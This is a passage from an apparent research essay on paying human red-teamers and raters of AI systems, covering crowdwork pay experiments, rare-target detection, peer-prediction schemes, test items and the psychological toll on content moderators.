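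The last measure, the threat of dismissal, risks reducing coverage. A contractor who spends a month on a neglected kind of attack and finds nothing looks the same as a bad contractor, so the threat pushes her back towards attacks that reliably work, even though the flat wage was meant to let her try others. The basic scheme also lets red-teamers attempt the requests in any order and look for the easiest. This makes sense for a cautious estimate of risk, because real criminals can't choose so freely, but it leaves the hard requests until last.

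Clymer and colleagues mention a variant that scores red-teamers by the category in which they have fulfilled the fewest requests, to keep their successes balanced. Under this rule, the tester with 100 hours would spend 10 hours in the familiar area and 90 in the neglected one, the reverse of her split under equal pay. She would make about 9.5 findings in each area, and her total would fall from 31.6 to 19. If nobody could get past the safeguards in one category, every score would be zero and the bonus would motivate no one.

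These rules protect better against red-teamers who don't want to find failures than against a developer who doesn't want to find them. In the example, the developer hires the red team, sets its pay and commissions the experts who write the list of harmful requests. It promises not to release an assistant whose estimated risk is above a fixed threshold, and to correct the problem within a month if the risk rises later. The promise attaches consequences to the test results, but it also gives the developer a reason to prefer a list that omits the requests most likely to succeed.

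## How annotation workers respond to pay

Economic models of testing assume that people put their hours where they expect to earn the most. Most of the evidence on this assumption comes from annotation (small paid jobs such as labelling images or transcribing speech), and the main experiments ran on Mechanical Turk more than ten years ago. These experiments only partly support the assumption. Workers do more of a job when it pays more, but whether they also do it better depends on the job and on how likely they think they are to get a reward.

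### More pay, more work

Mason and Watts (2009) asked workers to sort sets of images and paid them 1, 5 or 10 cents a set. They advertised every job at 1 cent and paid the rest as a bonus, so that the higher rates wouldn't attract a different kind of worker. People on the higher rates sorted more sets but didn't sort them any better. In a second experiment, with word puzzles, the quality of the work had more to do with how much people enjoyed such puzzles than with their pay.

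The extra quantity helps an organiser because neglected cases need more hours. But these workers only decided how long to stay with one job, whereas a red-teamer who can earn a bonus on hard cases has to choose between two kinds of work. None of the main experiments gave workers that choice. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) took it as obvious in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that most workers would pick the better paid of two otherwise identical jobs. That is surely right, but hard cases differ from easy ones in more than pay.

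Harris (2011) got better work by paying for accuracy. Workers screened 48 job applicants' CVs at 6 cents each, and an experienced recruiter had already marked 17 of the applicants as suitable. Without a bonus, workers accepted about 33% of the suitable applicants, and 47% of those they accepted were suitable. With a 3-cent bonus for each answer that matched the recruiter's, the figures rose to 67% and 82%. A scheme that combined a 6-cent bonus with the threat of a pay cut did slightly better, though the larger bonus may explain that. About 100 people started each version. Harris posted the versions as separate jobs, so each may have attracted different people.

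Harris's bonus rewarded workers for agreeing with one expert, a recruiter. A worker who spotted a good applicant the recruiter had overlooked would have lost money by saying so. In AI testing, the same bonus would reward people for confirming what the organiser already believes, which would do little to uncover cases the organiser has missed.

### When a bonus improves the work

Other experiments found that bonuses made little difference. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social and financial incentives and found that workers did best when their pay depended on anticipating other workers' answers. Ordinary bonuses for accuracy had little effect, but they were only 3 cents on top of 30 cents. To explain why the results conflicted, Ho and colleagues offered a $1 bonus on top of a $0.50 base payment in four different tasks.

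| Task | Workers | Condition for the bonus | Effect of the bonus | Did people who took longer do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 planted typos in an article | 1,000, split among six pay schemes | Find 75% of the typos that other workers found | 1.3 more typos | Yes, 0.42 typos a minute |
| Spotting differences in 20 pairs of images | 800 invited, split among four schemes | 80% correct | More correct answers than under any other scheme | Yes, 0.17 answers a minute |
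| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | 90% of words correct | No significant change from about 95% accuracy | No |
| Transcribing speech in heavy accents | 400 | 80%, 85% or 90% of words correct | No significant change from about 75% accuracy | No |

The bonus helped only on tasks where people who spent longer also got better results, which Ho and colleagues call effort-responsive. Workers could already read most of the handwriting, so there was little room for improvement. Accented speech is more worrying, because workers got a quarter of the words wrong and the bonus still didn't help. Apparently they couldn't make out the words however hard they listened.

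A bonus should help testers find a neglected failure if, like the typos, it takes patience to find. If, like the accents, it takes a skill that the testers lack, such as knowledge of chemistry or a language they don't speak, the organiser needs different testers.

Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot at a fixed wage to see whether people who take longer do better. This is cheap and sensible when the task is finding typos, but it works badly for rare failures. If testers find one serious failure in 50 hours, 50 people working an hour each will find about one, which is too few to show a trend.

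Of the four tasks, proofreading and spotting differences are the most like red-teaming, since both involve searching. But proofreaders know what a typo looks like, and there was one in roughly every 30 words. Someone looking for a kind of failure that nobody has described doesn't know what it looks like or whether it exists. The handwriting, speech and CV tasks are plain labelling, so their results are even weaker evidence about open-ended search.

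### What workers believe about their pay

Ho and colleagues describe a worker who chooses the quality of her work, *q*, to maximise

*U*(*q*) = *p* × *P*(base | *q*) + *b* × *P*(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*)

Here *p* is the base payment, *b* is the bonus and *c* is the cost of the work to the worker, including boredom. The two probabilities are her estimates of how likely she is to get each payment. The standard economic model treats the base payment as certain, but on Mechanical Turk whoever posted the job can reject the work, and then the worker gets nothing and her approval rating falls.

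A bonus works only if the worker believes that more effort will improve her chances of earning it. Suppose a tester values an hour of her effort at $15, and an extra hour on a neglected area has a 10% chance of earning her a $300 bonus. The hour is worth $30 on average, so she should spend it. But if she thinks the chance is 2%, the hour seems to be worth $6 and she won't. The organiser could raise the bonus above $750, or show her evidence that the area contains failures. If that evidence raised her estimate to 10%, any bonus above $150 would be enough.

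In the proofreading task, people who had to find every typo that other workers had found to earn a bonus did no better than people offered no bonus, perhaps because some gave up. The wording of the target also mattered. People told to find 25% of the typos that other workers found, which was about five, found 1.9 more than people told to find five. They may have thought that 25% meant more. A red-teamer who has to find "one failure" in a neglected area may likewise stop at one.

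#### Doubts about whether work will count

In another version of the proofreading task, Ho and colleagues promised workers the base payment if they found at least one typo. When no bonus was offered, these workers found 1.5 fewer typos than workers without the promise, who were apparently more careful because they feared rejection. That fear would also explain why an unconditional extra dollar improved the work as much as the bonus did, since workers had more to lose if their work was rejected. The bonus was cheaper, at an average total of $0.97 a worker compared with $1.50 for the unconditional increase.

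The same fear of rejection is probably harmful when the goal is to test neglected cases. Reviewers are more likely to reject unusual findings than familiar ones, so a tester who is unsure of the rules has a reason to submit familiar ones. Guaranteeing pay even when a search finds nothing would remove that pressure. The typo results suggest the guarantee might also reduce effort, but it made no significant difference among workers who could earn the bonus. This favours combining a guaranteed wage with a bonus.

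#### Getting used to a rate

Workers also judge their pay by what they have seen before, which psychologists call anchoring. When Mason and Watts asked people what a fair rate would have been, those paid 1, 5 and 10 cents named about 5, 8 and 13 cents. Workers at all three rates felt slightly underpaid, so the higher rates gave them no reason to work more carefully.

Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found that the size of a bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort, but that both rose when the bonus increased between two similar tasks and fell when it decreased. Ho and colleagues point out that the smallest bonus in that experiment was four times the base payment and that no group worked without one, so the experiment can't show that bonuses are useless. In their own proofreading task, a 5-cent bonus had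 no effect, but workers found about 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar.

Because of anchoring, a bonus for neglected cases will probably work best on testers who already know the ordinary rate. Anchoring also makes the bonus awkward to withdraw. To keep coverage good, an organiser has to move the bonus whenever a gap is filled, and testers in the area that loses it will feel they have taken a pay cut. Cutting the rate for easy findings would have the same drawback.

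#### Rare successes

None of these experiments tested pay that workers seldom receive. The average payment of $0.97 implies that about 47% of the proofreaders earned their bonus. A daily 50% chance of $40 and a daily 1% chance of $2,000 both average $20 a day, but the variance of the second is 99 times as large. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the cost of the risk to the worker is also 99 times as large. After 100 days on the second scheme, a worker has a 37% chance of having earned nothing.

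Testers who rely on this income for rent will probably prefer easy findings, even when rare ones pay more on average. The organiser can raise the average pay for rare findings to make up for the risk, or pay testers partly for the search itself. Some testers may prefer the gamble, but building a programme around them would be risky.

#### Interest in the work

Small payments can also worsen performance. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered 50 IQ questions. A large enough bonus for correct answers improved their scores, but students offered a very small bonus scored worse than those offered none. One explanation is that money displaces enjoyment or pride in the work, though psychologists disagree. Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues also used an IQ questionnaire, on Mechanical Turk, and found that performance didn't simply rise with pay.

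A token bonus for neglected cases might therefore be worse than none, particularly for people who would have explored out of curiosity.

### Deciding when to offer a bonus

Offering everyone a bonus wastes money on people who would have done good work anyway. Yin and Chen (2015), in *Bonus or Not?*, built a system that decides before each task whether to offer a bonus. Workers searched nine grids of letters for a word hidden 11 times in each. Each puzzle paid 5 cents, and "bonus" puzzles paid another 5 cents if the worker found the word at least nine times.

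The system uses a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each worker is in one of several states that nobody can observe. The model estimates how likely a worker in each state is to do well, and how likely she is to move to another state, with and without a bonus. Yin and Chen fitted it to the results of 50 workers who had received bonus offers at random, and found that two states were enough. After each puzzle, the system updates its estimate of the worker's state and offers a bonus on the next one if the predicted improvement in her work is worth the cost.

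The exact calculation is usually too slow, so they tried three shortcuts. The first looks only two puzzles ahead. The second picks the worker's most likely sequence of states and treats it as certain. The third calculates the value of a bonus in each state and averages these values, weighted by each state's probability.

When a good answer was worth 15 cents to the organiser, offering no bonus was the best of the simple schemes, because bonuses on every puzzle, or on a random half, cost more than the improvement was worth. All three shortcuts clearly beat bonuses on every puzzle. They also beat the no-bonus scheme, by 3.11%, 27.22% and 12.89% respectively, but with 50 workers per scheme, only the 27.22% gain was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), and correcting for testing three shortcuts would make even that doubtful.

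The best shortcut offered workers who did well on half the puzzles or fewer a bonus on an average of six of the nine. It offered the rest a bonus on an average of 0.49 puzzles. Yin and Chen worry that this could eventually drive good workers away. Workers who understood the system would also have a reason to start badly.

Rare failures pose a further difficulty because the system estimates effort from success. A diligent tester with a 2% chance of success on each attempt has an 83% chance of finding nothing in nine attempts. The system would therefore have to use her transcripts as well as her results to estimate her effort.

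### Bosses, keyword lists and red-teamers

Unlike crowdworkers, who choose their jobs and rarely deal with a manager, professional red-teamers have managers, and what those managers want may matter more than a bonus. *Organization Matters* interviewed 17 red-teamers and people in related jobs in China, more than half of whom had less than a year of red-teaming experience.

Some workers chose what to test from a list. One was on a four-person team at a social media company, where each member monitored a different set of keywords and the team's discussions didn't go beyond those words. An outside expert on a government chatbot received between four and five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A team that works this way can cover its whole list without anyone looking for problems outside it.

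Managers sometimes discouraged findings, and a $500 bonus for a neglected failure is a poor incentive for someone whose boss doesn't want to hear about it. On the fifth day of testing, one red-teamer's boss hinted that the "blue team", the colleagues who defend the system, should win to avoid trouble later. When another team broke into a weather system and could pause its sensors, furious managers told them to stop the attacks. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second-worst in its industry on safety compliance, since regulators would go after the worst.

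One manager pushed in the other direction, telling testers to use their imagination and avoid published attacks, on the assumption that engineers would already have fixed those. This encourages variety but leaves published attacks untested even if they still work. Another interviewee thought that red-teamers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model looked for faults in predictable places.

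The researchers found many of their interviewees through other interviewees, and the sample is far too small to show how common any of this is. They also didn't compare pay schemes. But the accounts suggest that an organiser should check what red-teamers' managers reward before adding a bonus.

### The human cost of disturbing cases

Some cases, such as child abuse, go untested partly because people don't want to look at them. A bonus could get these cases tested, but it would pay people to expose themselves to material they would otherwise avoid.

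The best figures on the possible harm come from content moderators, who review violent and sexual material for online platforms. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators working for international contractors and studied a second group of 45 people in the United States, which included data labellers and technical support staff for comparison. About 26% of the moderators in each group scored above the cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and between 42% and 49% scored above the cutoff for depression. In clinical interviews, the American moderators were about eight times as likely as the comparison workers to have a current mood disorder. That gap is large, although the American sample was small and people who chose to take part may differ from other moderators.

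It is unclear whether red-teaming is easier or harder on people than moderation. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that it carries an additional risk because red-teamers play the part of the abuser or extremist and help to create the material. The paper cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. Participants knew that the learner wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, though less when she communicated only by text. This is suggestive, but stress during an experiment doesn't show that red-teaming causes lasting illness. The paper also acknowledges that Anthropic's workers felt positive about their task, while red-teamers in other accounts described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts.

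Workers are often poorly protected. Most of the companies in *Organization Matters* offered no formal psychological support. One interviewee said managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, because men complained or left and managers saw women as more "stable". Pendse and colleagues add that many red-teamers are not full employees and may lack health benefits, and that confidentiality rules can stop them from talking about their work.

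Higher pay doesn't make the material less harmful, and a bonus will most tempt the people who most need the money. If the bonus doubles a tester's hourly earnings, she gives up half of what she could make when she refuses the work. An organiser could avoid this by offering equally well-paid work on other neglected cases.

Gauthier and colleagues recommend limits on daily exposure, a supportive team, training in coping skills and software features that reduce intrusive memories. They didn't test these measures, and their results suggest that hours of exposure are only part of the problem, since moderators who thought worse of their workplace culture also tended to be more depressed. Still, it seems sensible to pair any bonus for disturbing cases with at least a daily limit. Without one, a few people could take on most of the exposure, just as a small group of Anthropic's crowdworkers produced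 most of the attacks.

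## Paying raters to report rare failures

A rater who is given a neglected case may still pass a chatbot reply that contains a rare failure instead of reporting it, either because almost all the other replies she sees are normal or because her pay depends on matching colleagues who will probably pass it.

### Why people miss rare things

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in baggage screening and medical imaging. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in simulated baggage images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did.

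Even trained experts miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later saw all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. People miss even more when targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time.

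The evidence closest to AI rating comes from a medical labelling app, on which 803 people judged whether skin marks were cancers or harmless moles. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, varied the share of cancers (20% or 50%) and whether people learned the right answer after each image. With feedback, people were more reluctant to call a mark cancer when cancers were rare, and so missed more of them. The difference disappeared without feedback. Nobody had told people how common cancers were, so they had little other way of finding out.

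That matters for AI testing, where raters often get no feedback. Raters who don't know that failures are rare may not become reluctant to report them, but many do know, because the organiser has told them or because the failures are obvious once seen. The text of a chatbot's reply is also very different from a picture of a mole. In the closest comparable test, *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, people judged 20 political speeches without feedback, and their overall accuracy was about the same whether four or sixteen of the speeches were fake.

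#### Voting can make it worse

Organisers usually deal with individual mistakes by asking several raters and taking the majority answer. This works if each rater is right more often than not. But if each rater independently misses 70% of failures, the majority answer of seven raters misses 87%.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) found a mild case of this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, which reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of them, and larger groups missed more than smaller ones. When 25% were cancerous, individual students did better and adding votes helped.

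### When a rater should say "failure"

A rater who reports fewer failures when they are rare isn't necessarily careless. Signal detection theory, which describes decisions made on uncertain evidence, gives the rule that maximises her expected pay. She should report a failure if

P(evidence | failure) / P(evidence | fine) > [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [(*V*ₚ + *C*ₐ) / (*V*ₕ + *C*ₘ)]

The left side is how many times more likely this evidence is if the output is a failure than if it is harmless. On the right, *p* is the prevalence of failures, *V*ₕ is the pay for correctly reporting a failure (a hit), *V*ₚ is the pay for correctly passing a harmless output, *C*ₐ is the penalty for a false alarm and *C*ₘ is the penalty for a miss.

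With equal payoffs the second bracket is 1, so at 1% prevalence the evidence must favour "failure" by 0.99/0.01, or 99 to 1. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) quotes Facebook's report that about 2 in 1,000 posts contain hate speech. At that rate the threshold is 499 to 1. A rater who follows the rule makes the fewest mistakes possible, but she passes most of the failures because nearly all of her mistakes are misses.

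The organiser can lower raters' threshold for reporting an output by paying more for each failure they correctly report. Suppose raters check 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are failures, and face no penalties for mistakes. Suppose also that the average failure looks two standard deviations worse than the average harmless output.

| Pay for a hit, relative to pay for a correct pass | Evidence needed | Failures reported, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 |
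|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 9.9 to 1 | 44 | 158 |
| 99 | 1 to 1 | 84 | 1,571 |

Someone has to check each report. Raising the pay for hits from 1 to 10 adds about five checks for each extra failure found, while raising it from 10 to 99 adds about 36. If a check costs $2, the second increase is worthwhile only if catching a failure is worth more than about $73, before counting the bonuses. If the organiser paid only for hits, raters would do best by flagging everything, so the organiser also has to pay for correct passes or penalise false alarms.

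#### Do people respond to such pay?

Higher rewards do help people find rare targets, though less than the formula implies. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, had people look for three targets, one of which made up only 10% of the targets shown. In one experiment, people earned seven points for finding the rare target and fewer for the others. In another, they earned two points for every correct answer. The higher reward made people faster at finding the rare target and less likely to miss it, but they still did better on the common ones. Each experiment had only 36 participants, the comparison between the two was exploratory, and the points earned only entries in a £25 lottery.

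Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite earlier work by Navalpakkam and colleagues in which rewards completely restored detection of rare targets, but also studies by Won and Leber and by Clark and Gilchrist that contradict it. Those experiments mostly used a single target, whereas someone rating a chatbot has to watch for many kinds of failure at once.

Pay may also address the wrong cause of misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention. A bonus for hits makes a rater more willing to report what she notices. If she has stopped reading, the bonus won't help much, but shorter sessions might.

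### Hidden test items

An organiser can pay raters for correctly reporting failures only when it knows which outputs are failures. The usual solution is to mix in hidden test items that have known answers and look like the rest of the work. These items also make failures more common in what the rater sees. If 1% of the real outputs are failures, and a third of the work is test items, half of them failures, then about 17% of what the rater sees will be failures. To make the fewest mistakes, the rater should then report a failure when the evidence favours one by about 5 to 1, instead of 99 to 1 without the test items.

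The effect on pay is stronger. If a rater's pay depends only on test items and she can't tell which they are, the failure rate that matters to her is the rate among test items. When half of them are failures, she should report anything that looks more like a failure than not, however rare failures are in the real work.

Epping and colleagues tried this with 290 people on the app that Wolfe used. A third of the images were test items with feedback, and only accuracy on those counted toward prizes of $1 to $30. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the other images, but either 20% or 50% of the test items. By the formula, those two shares mean thresholds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 1.

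With 20%, people missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. With 50%, they missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms, so the two rates were much closer. We can't tell from the experiment whether people were responding to the prizes or had learned to expect more cancer, but an organiser gets both effects either way. A prevalence of 20% is also far from rare, so the effect may be larger or smaller for failures that occur once in a thousand outputs.

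#### Test items help only with the failures they contain

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of the displays. The researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with known targets and feedback. When all 50 contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. They improved slightly even at finding a letter that appeared in only 20% of the extra displays. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra displays, which may explain these results.

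This is a serious limitation for coverage. An organiser can include a few examples of every failure on its list, but it can't write test items for failures nobody has thought of. Raters trained on insults and bomb recipes may be no quicker to notice other kinds of failure.

False alarms didn't rise in Becker and colleagues' experiments, probably because a T is unmistakable once someone looks straight at it. Chatbot replies are more like the blood cells, which are harder to judge. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues had tried earlier. Only bursts of common targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms.

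Raters must also be paid for the time they spend on test items. If these make up a third of the work, each real label costs 50% more. The money may be better spent on a second rater. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

#### Correcting the answers afterwards

It can be cheaper to leave the raters' caution alone and adjust for it. Epping and colleagues asked some people for the probability that a cell was cancerous instead of a yes or no. They then transformed each probability *p* into a corrected one, *f*, using

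ln[*f* / (1 − *f*)] = *α* ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] + *β*

and chose *α* and *β* to fit the test items. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 1.5, for example, an estimate of 30% becomes 66%.

When cancerous cells were rare among the test items, correcting each person's estimates separately raised the miss rate to about 60%. But when Epping and colleagues averaged nine people's corrected estimates and then corrected the averages, the miss rate fell to about 9%, compared with 28% for nine yes-or-no votes, and the false-alarm rate was only 3%. The method needs enough known failures to estimate *α* and *β*, so it suits common kinds of failure better than neglected ones.

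### Pay for agreeing with colleagues

Often nobody knows the right answer or finding it costs too much, so an organiser can instead pay raters for agreeing with one another. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) describes the basic version, in which a rater earns a fixed sum if her answer matches that of a randomly chosen colleague and nothing if it doesn't. This works tolerably well when both answers are common, but it discourages raters from reporting rare failures.

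Suppose 2% of outputs are failures and every rater correctly judges 90% of both failures and harmless outputs. If an output looks like a failure to a rater, the probability that it is one is 0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 15.5%, because most apparent failures are harmless outputs that she has misjudged. The chance that a colleague will also say "failure" is 0.155 × 0.9 + 0.845 × 0.1, or about 22%. If matching the colleague's answer pays $1, she expects 22 cents for reporting what she saw and 78 cents for saying "fine".

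Paying for accuracy wouldn't help here unless correct reports of failure paid extra. The rater's evidence favours "failure" by 9 to 1, but at 2% prevalence it would have to exceed 49 to 1 for a failure to be more likely than not. The organiser still wants her report because it can be combined with others. Two raters who independently say "failure" raise the probability of a real failure to 62%, and three raise it to 94%.

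#### The peer truth serum

The remedy Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) propose in *Peer Truth Serum* is to pay more for matching on a rare answer. In the simplest version, the organiser divides the reward for a match by the answer's overall frequency. In the example, raters say "failure" for 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.6% of outputs and "fine" for 88.4%. A match on "failure" pays 1/0.116 = 8.62, and a match on "fine" pays 1.13.

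| What the rater sees | Agreement pay for "failure" | Agreement pay for "fine" | Peer truth serum for "failure" | Peer truth serum for "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An apparent failure | 0.22 | 0.78 | 1.93 | 0.88 |
| Nothing wrong | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Honesty now pays best in both cases. The scheme works only if seeing a failure raises a rater's estimate of how often colleagues will say "failure" by a larger factor than it raises her estimate for any other answer. That holds here, since the estimate rises from 11.6% to 22%. The rater also has to believe that her colleagues are honest, and she has to accept some risk, because a truthful report of "failure" still earns nothing 78% of the time.

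#### Two related mechanisms

*On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) lists Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum among the earlier schemes of this kind. Each rater gives her own answer and predicts how others will answer. One part of her reward depends on how accurate her prediction was. The other is the logarithm of the ratio of the share of raters who gave her answer to the geometric mean of the shares that raters predicted for it. An answer therefore scores higher when it is more common than raters predicted. If raters predicted that 12% would say "failure" and 20% did, everyone who said "failure" scores ln(0.20/0.12) = 0.51 on this part.

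This rewards honesty because people who hold a view tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't. With many raters on each output, the rater in the example expects to score about 0.15 for answering "failure" and −0.31 for answering "fine". The organiser doesn't need to know how common failures are, but raters must start with the same beliefs about how common they are, and each output needs many raters. Asking everyone for a prediction also takes time.

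In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a mechanism that does not require raters to make predictions. Two raters judge one shared output, and each also judges several others separately. They earn a reward for agreeing on the shared output, minus the rate at which their answers to the separate ones would agree by chance. If both raters always say "fine", they earn nothing, because their answers would agree by chance every time. The mechanism assumes yes-or-no questions, outputs similar enough to compare, and raters who are right more often than wrong.

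The reward for honesty is very small when failures are rare. Two honest raters in the example agree 82% of the time, but their overall answer rates would produce 79.5% agreement by chance, so the average reward for honest work is only 0.025 per shared output. If half the outputs were failures, it would be 0.32. An organiser can multiply the payments, but this also multiplies their random variation.

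#### Collusion

Honesty is never the only equilibrium under these rules. If raters are paid simply for agreeing, those who all say "fine" match every time, while honest raters match 82% of the time and also have to read the outputs. Early peer-prediction schemes had the same weakness. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) cites a proof that always giving the same answer could be an equilibrium in those schemes and pay more than telling the truth.

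The peer truth serum does better if the organiser updates the frequencies. When everyone says "fine", its frequency is 100% and a match pays 1, less than the 1.12 that honest raters average. But if the organiser kept using last month's frequencies, raters who agreed to call everything a failure would earn 8.62 per match. Raters can also coordinate on something irrelevant, such as saying "failure" whenever a prompt begins with the letter Q and "fine" otherwise. They would then always match and average 2 per output, well above the honest rate. Pairing raters at random makes this harder, unless they share a chat group.

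Experiments give mixed results. In *Trick or treat*, a 2014 Mechanical Turk experiment cited in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), groups played a repeated game with peer-prediction payments. They learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, while most players who got no such payments told the truth. But honest answers took no effort in that game, so an incentive could improve little. Also in 2014, Faltings and colleagues used the peer truth serum to set bonuses on Mechanical Turk and reported that it reduced a bias that workers shared. In Shaw, Horton and Chen's comparison, the successful scheme was the Bayesian truth serum, which paid people for anticipating others' answers. It may have worked because making predictions led people to think harder. None of these experiments involved rare failures of AI systems.

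### Contracts for people who compare AI answers

Companies train chatbots partly on the judgements of people who read two replies and choose the better one. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model this work as a leader-follower game: the company announces a contract, then the rater decides how carefully to work. The contract has a base wage and a bonus. The company estimates each rater's care from *n* hidden test items and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough.

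Raters adjust their care to the contract. As the test becomes more reliable, they can relax until they are only just above the pass mark, where passing still depends on luck. Liu and colleagues prove that the company's loss, compared with being able to observe care directly, therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* ln *n*), where *n* is the number of test items. Going from 25 items to 100 reduces the loss by a factor of about 2.4. If care were fixed, the chance of misjudging a careful rater would fall exponentially with *n*, and a few dozen items would identify almost all careful raters.

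They recommend test items that have clear answers and look like ordinary work. To find them, they use a reward model, an AI system trained to predict which reply people will prefer, and pick the pairs of replies on which it is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's prediction matched the human label for over 90% of the pairs in the most confident tenth.

In a trial with 90 raters on the recruitment site Prolific, Liu and colleagues compared realistic test items with obvious checks, such as an instruction to pick the first reply. Raters who got all the test items right were also more accurate on the rest of the work than other raters, and this gap was larger with the realistic items. The trial shows that realistic items are better at identifying careful raters, but it doesn't show whether a bonus based on them makes people more careful.

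Choosing test items this way can penalize raters for noticing neglected failures. If the reward model confidently prefers a reply that contains a subtle falsehood, that pair may become a test item with the wrong answer, and a rater who notices the falsehood will lose marks. If one answer in ten were wrong, a perfectly careful rater would have a 12% chance of matching the answer key on all 20 items in a test. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts filter the items, and this step is essential for neglected failures. Experts should also add some failures that the model gets wrong.

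### Errors and minority judgements

Agreement pay and hidden test items both treat disagreement as a sign of poor work, and often it is. But a rater may disagree because she knows something her colleagues don't, such as the meaning of a slur in a dialect they don't speak. Or the question may have no single right answer, such as whether a joke about religion is offensive. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that differences in preference make it hard to tell whether a rater is paying attention.

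In the 2%-prevalence example, suppose a reply contains an insult that only some raters recognise, and the rest judge it as they would any harmless reply. Under agreement pay, a rater who recognises the insult gains by reporting it only if more than half of her colleagues recognise it too, whereas the peer truth serum lowers that threshold to 2%. Even this much lower threshold doesn't help a rater if nobody else recognises the insult, because she then expects to earn 0.86 for reporting "failure" and 1.02 for reporting "fine".

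Repeating a question is one way to tell a careless rater from a dissenter. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a companion paper to Liu and colleagues' work, develops a check on whether raters are consistent with themselves. Someone who clicks at random will often contradict her earlier answer, while someone with a settled minority view will repeat it. But a rater who says "fine" to everything, or who has misunderstood the instructions, will also repeat her answers.

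Where a fact is in dispute, having an expert check lone reports makes more sense than docking the rater's pay. In the example, about one failure report in six is correct, so at $2 a check the organiser would spend about $13 for each real failure, which is cheap if the failure is serious. A short written reason from the rater would make the checks quicker, and she should get her normal pay even when the expert disagrees.

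An expert can't settle a difference in values this way. If 8% of raters find a reply degrading and most of them belong to the group it describes, the organiser should record the split and who was on each side. Taking the majority answer would erase the failure from the data, and paying raters to agree with the majority would discourage the 8% from reporting it.

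## Paying more for errors the model makes with confidence

Raters can report a rare failure only if it appears among the outputs they check. An organiser can instead ask people to search for failures and pay them for what they find. Attenberg and colleagues built such a system, Beat the Machine, which paid the most for unknown unknowns, errors a model makes with high confidence.

### How the payment rule developed

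Beat the Machine tested two classifiers meant to keep advertisements away from hate speech and adult content. Workers on Mechanical Turk submitted the URLs of pages they expected a classifier to misjudge. They earned 1 cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier had misjudged. To make cheating harder, the researchers went elsewhere to recruit the judges who decided what each page contained.

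At first, workers waited from a few minutes to a few hours for a judge's decision, so they couldn't tell whether they were looking in the right places. The researchers then had the classifier assess each page immediately and asked the worker whether she agreed. If she didn't, she could submit the page for provisional points, which became cash once a judge confirmed the error.

Two worse problems then appeared. The researchers wanted hate speech that the classifier had missed, but workers mostly sent in harmless pages that it had called hateful. Such pages are far more common, and anyone can find them by looking through what the classifier flags. Some workers also submitted random pages and always claimed the classifier was wrong, which took almost no effort. If judges accepted just 2% of false claims, a false claim would earn up to 1 cent on average, five times the fixed payment for a page.

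The researchers responded by splitting the work into two jobs, one for finding offensive pages that the classifier had passed and one for finding harmless pages that it had flagged. A worker looking for missed hate speech could no longer earn anything from false alarms. The system could also immediately reject irrelevant pages, such as one the classifier clearly recognised as hateful.

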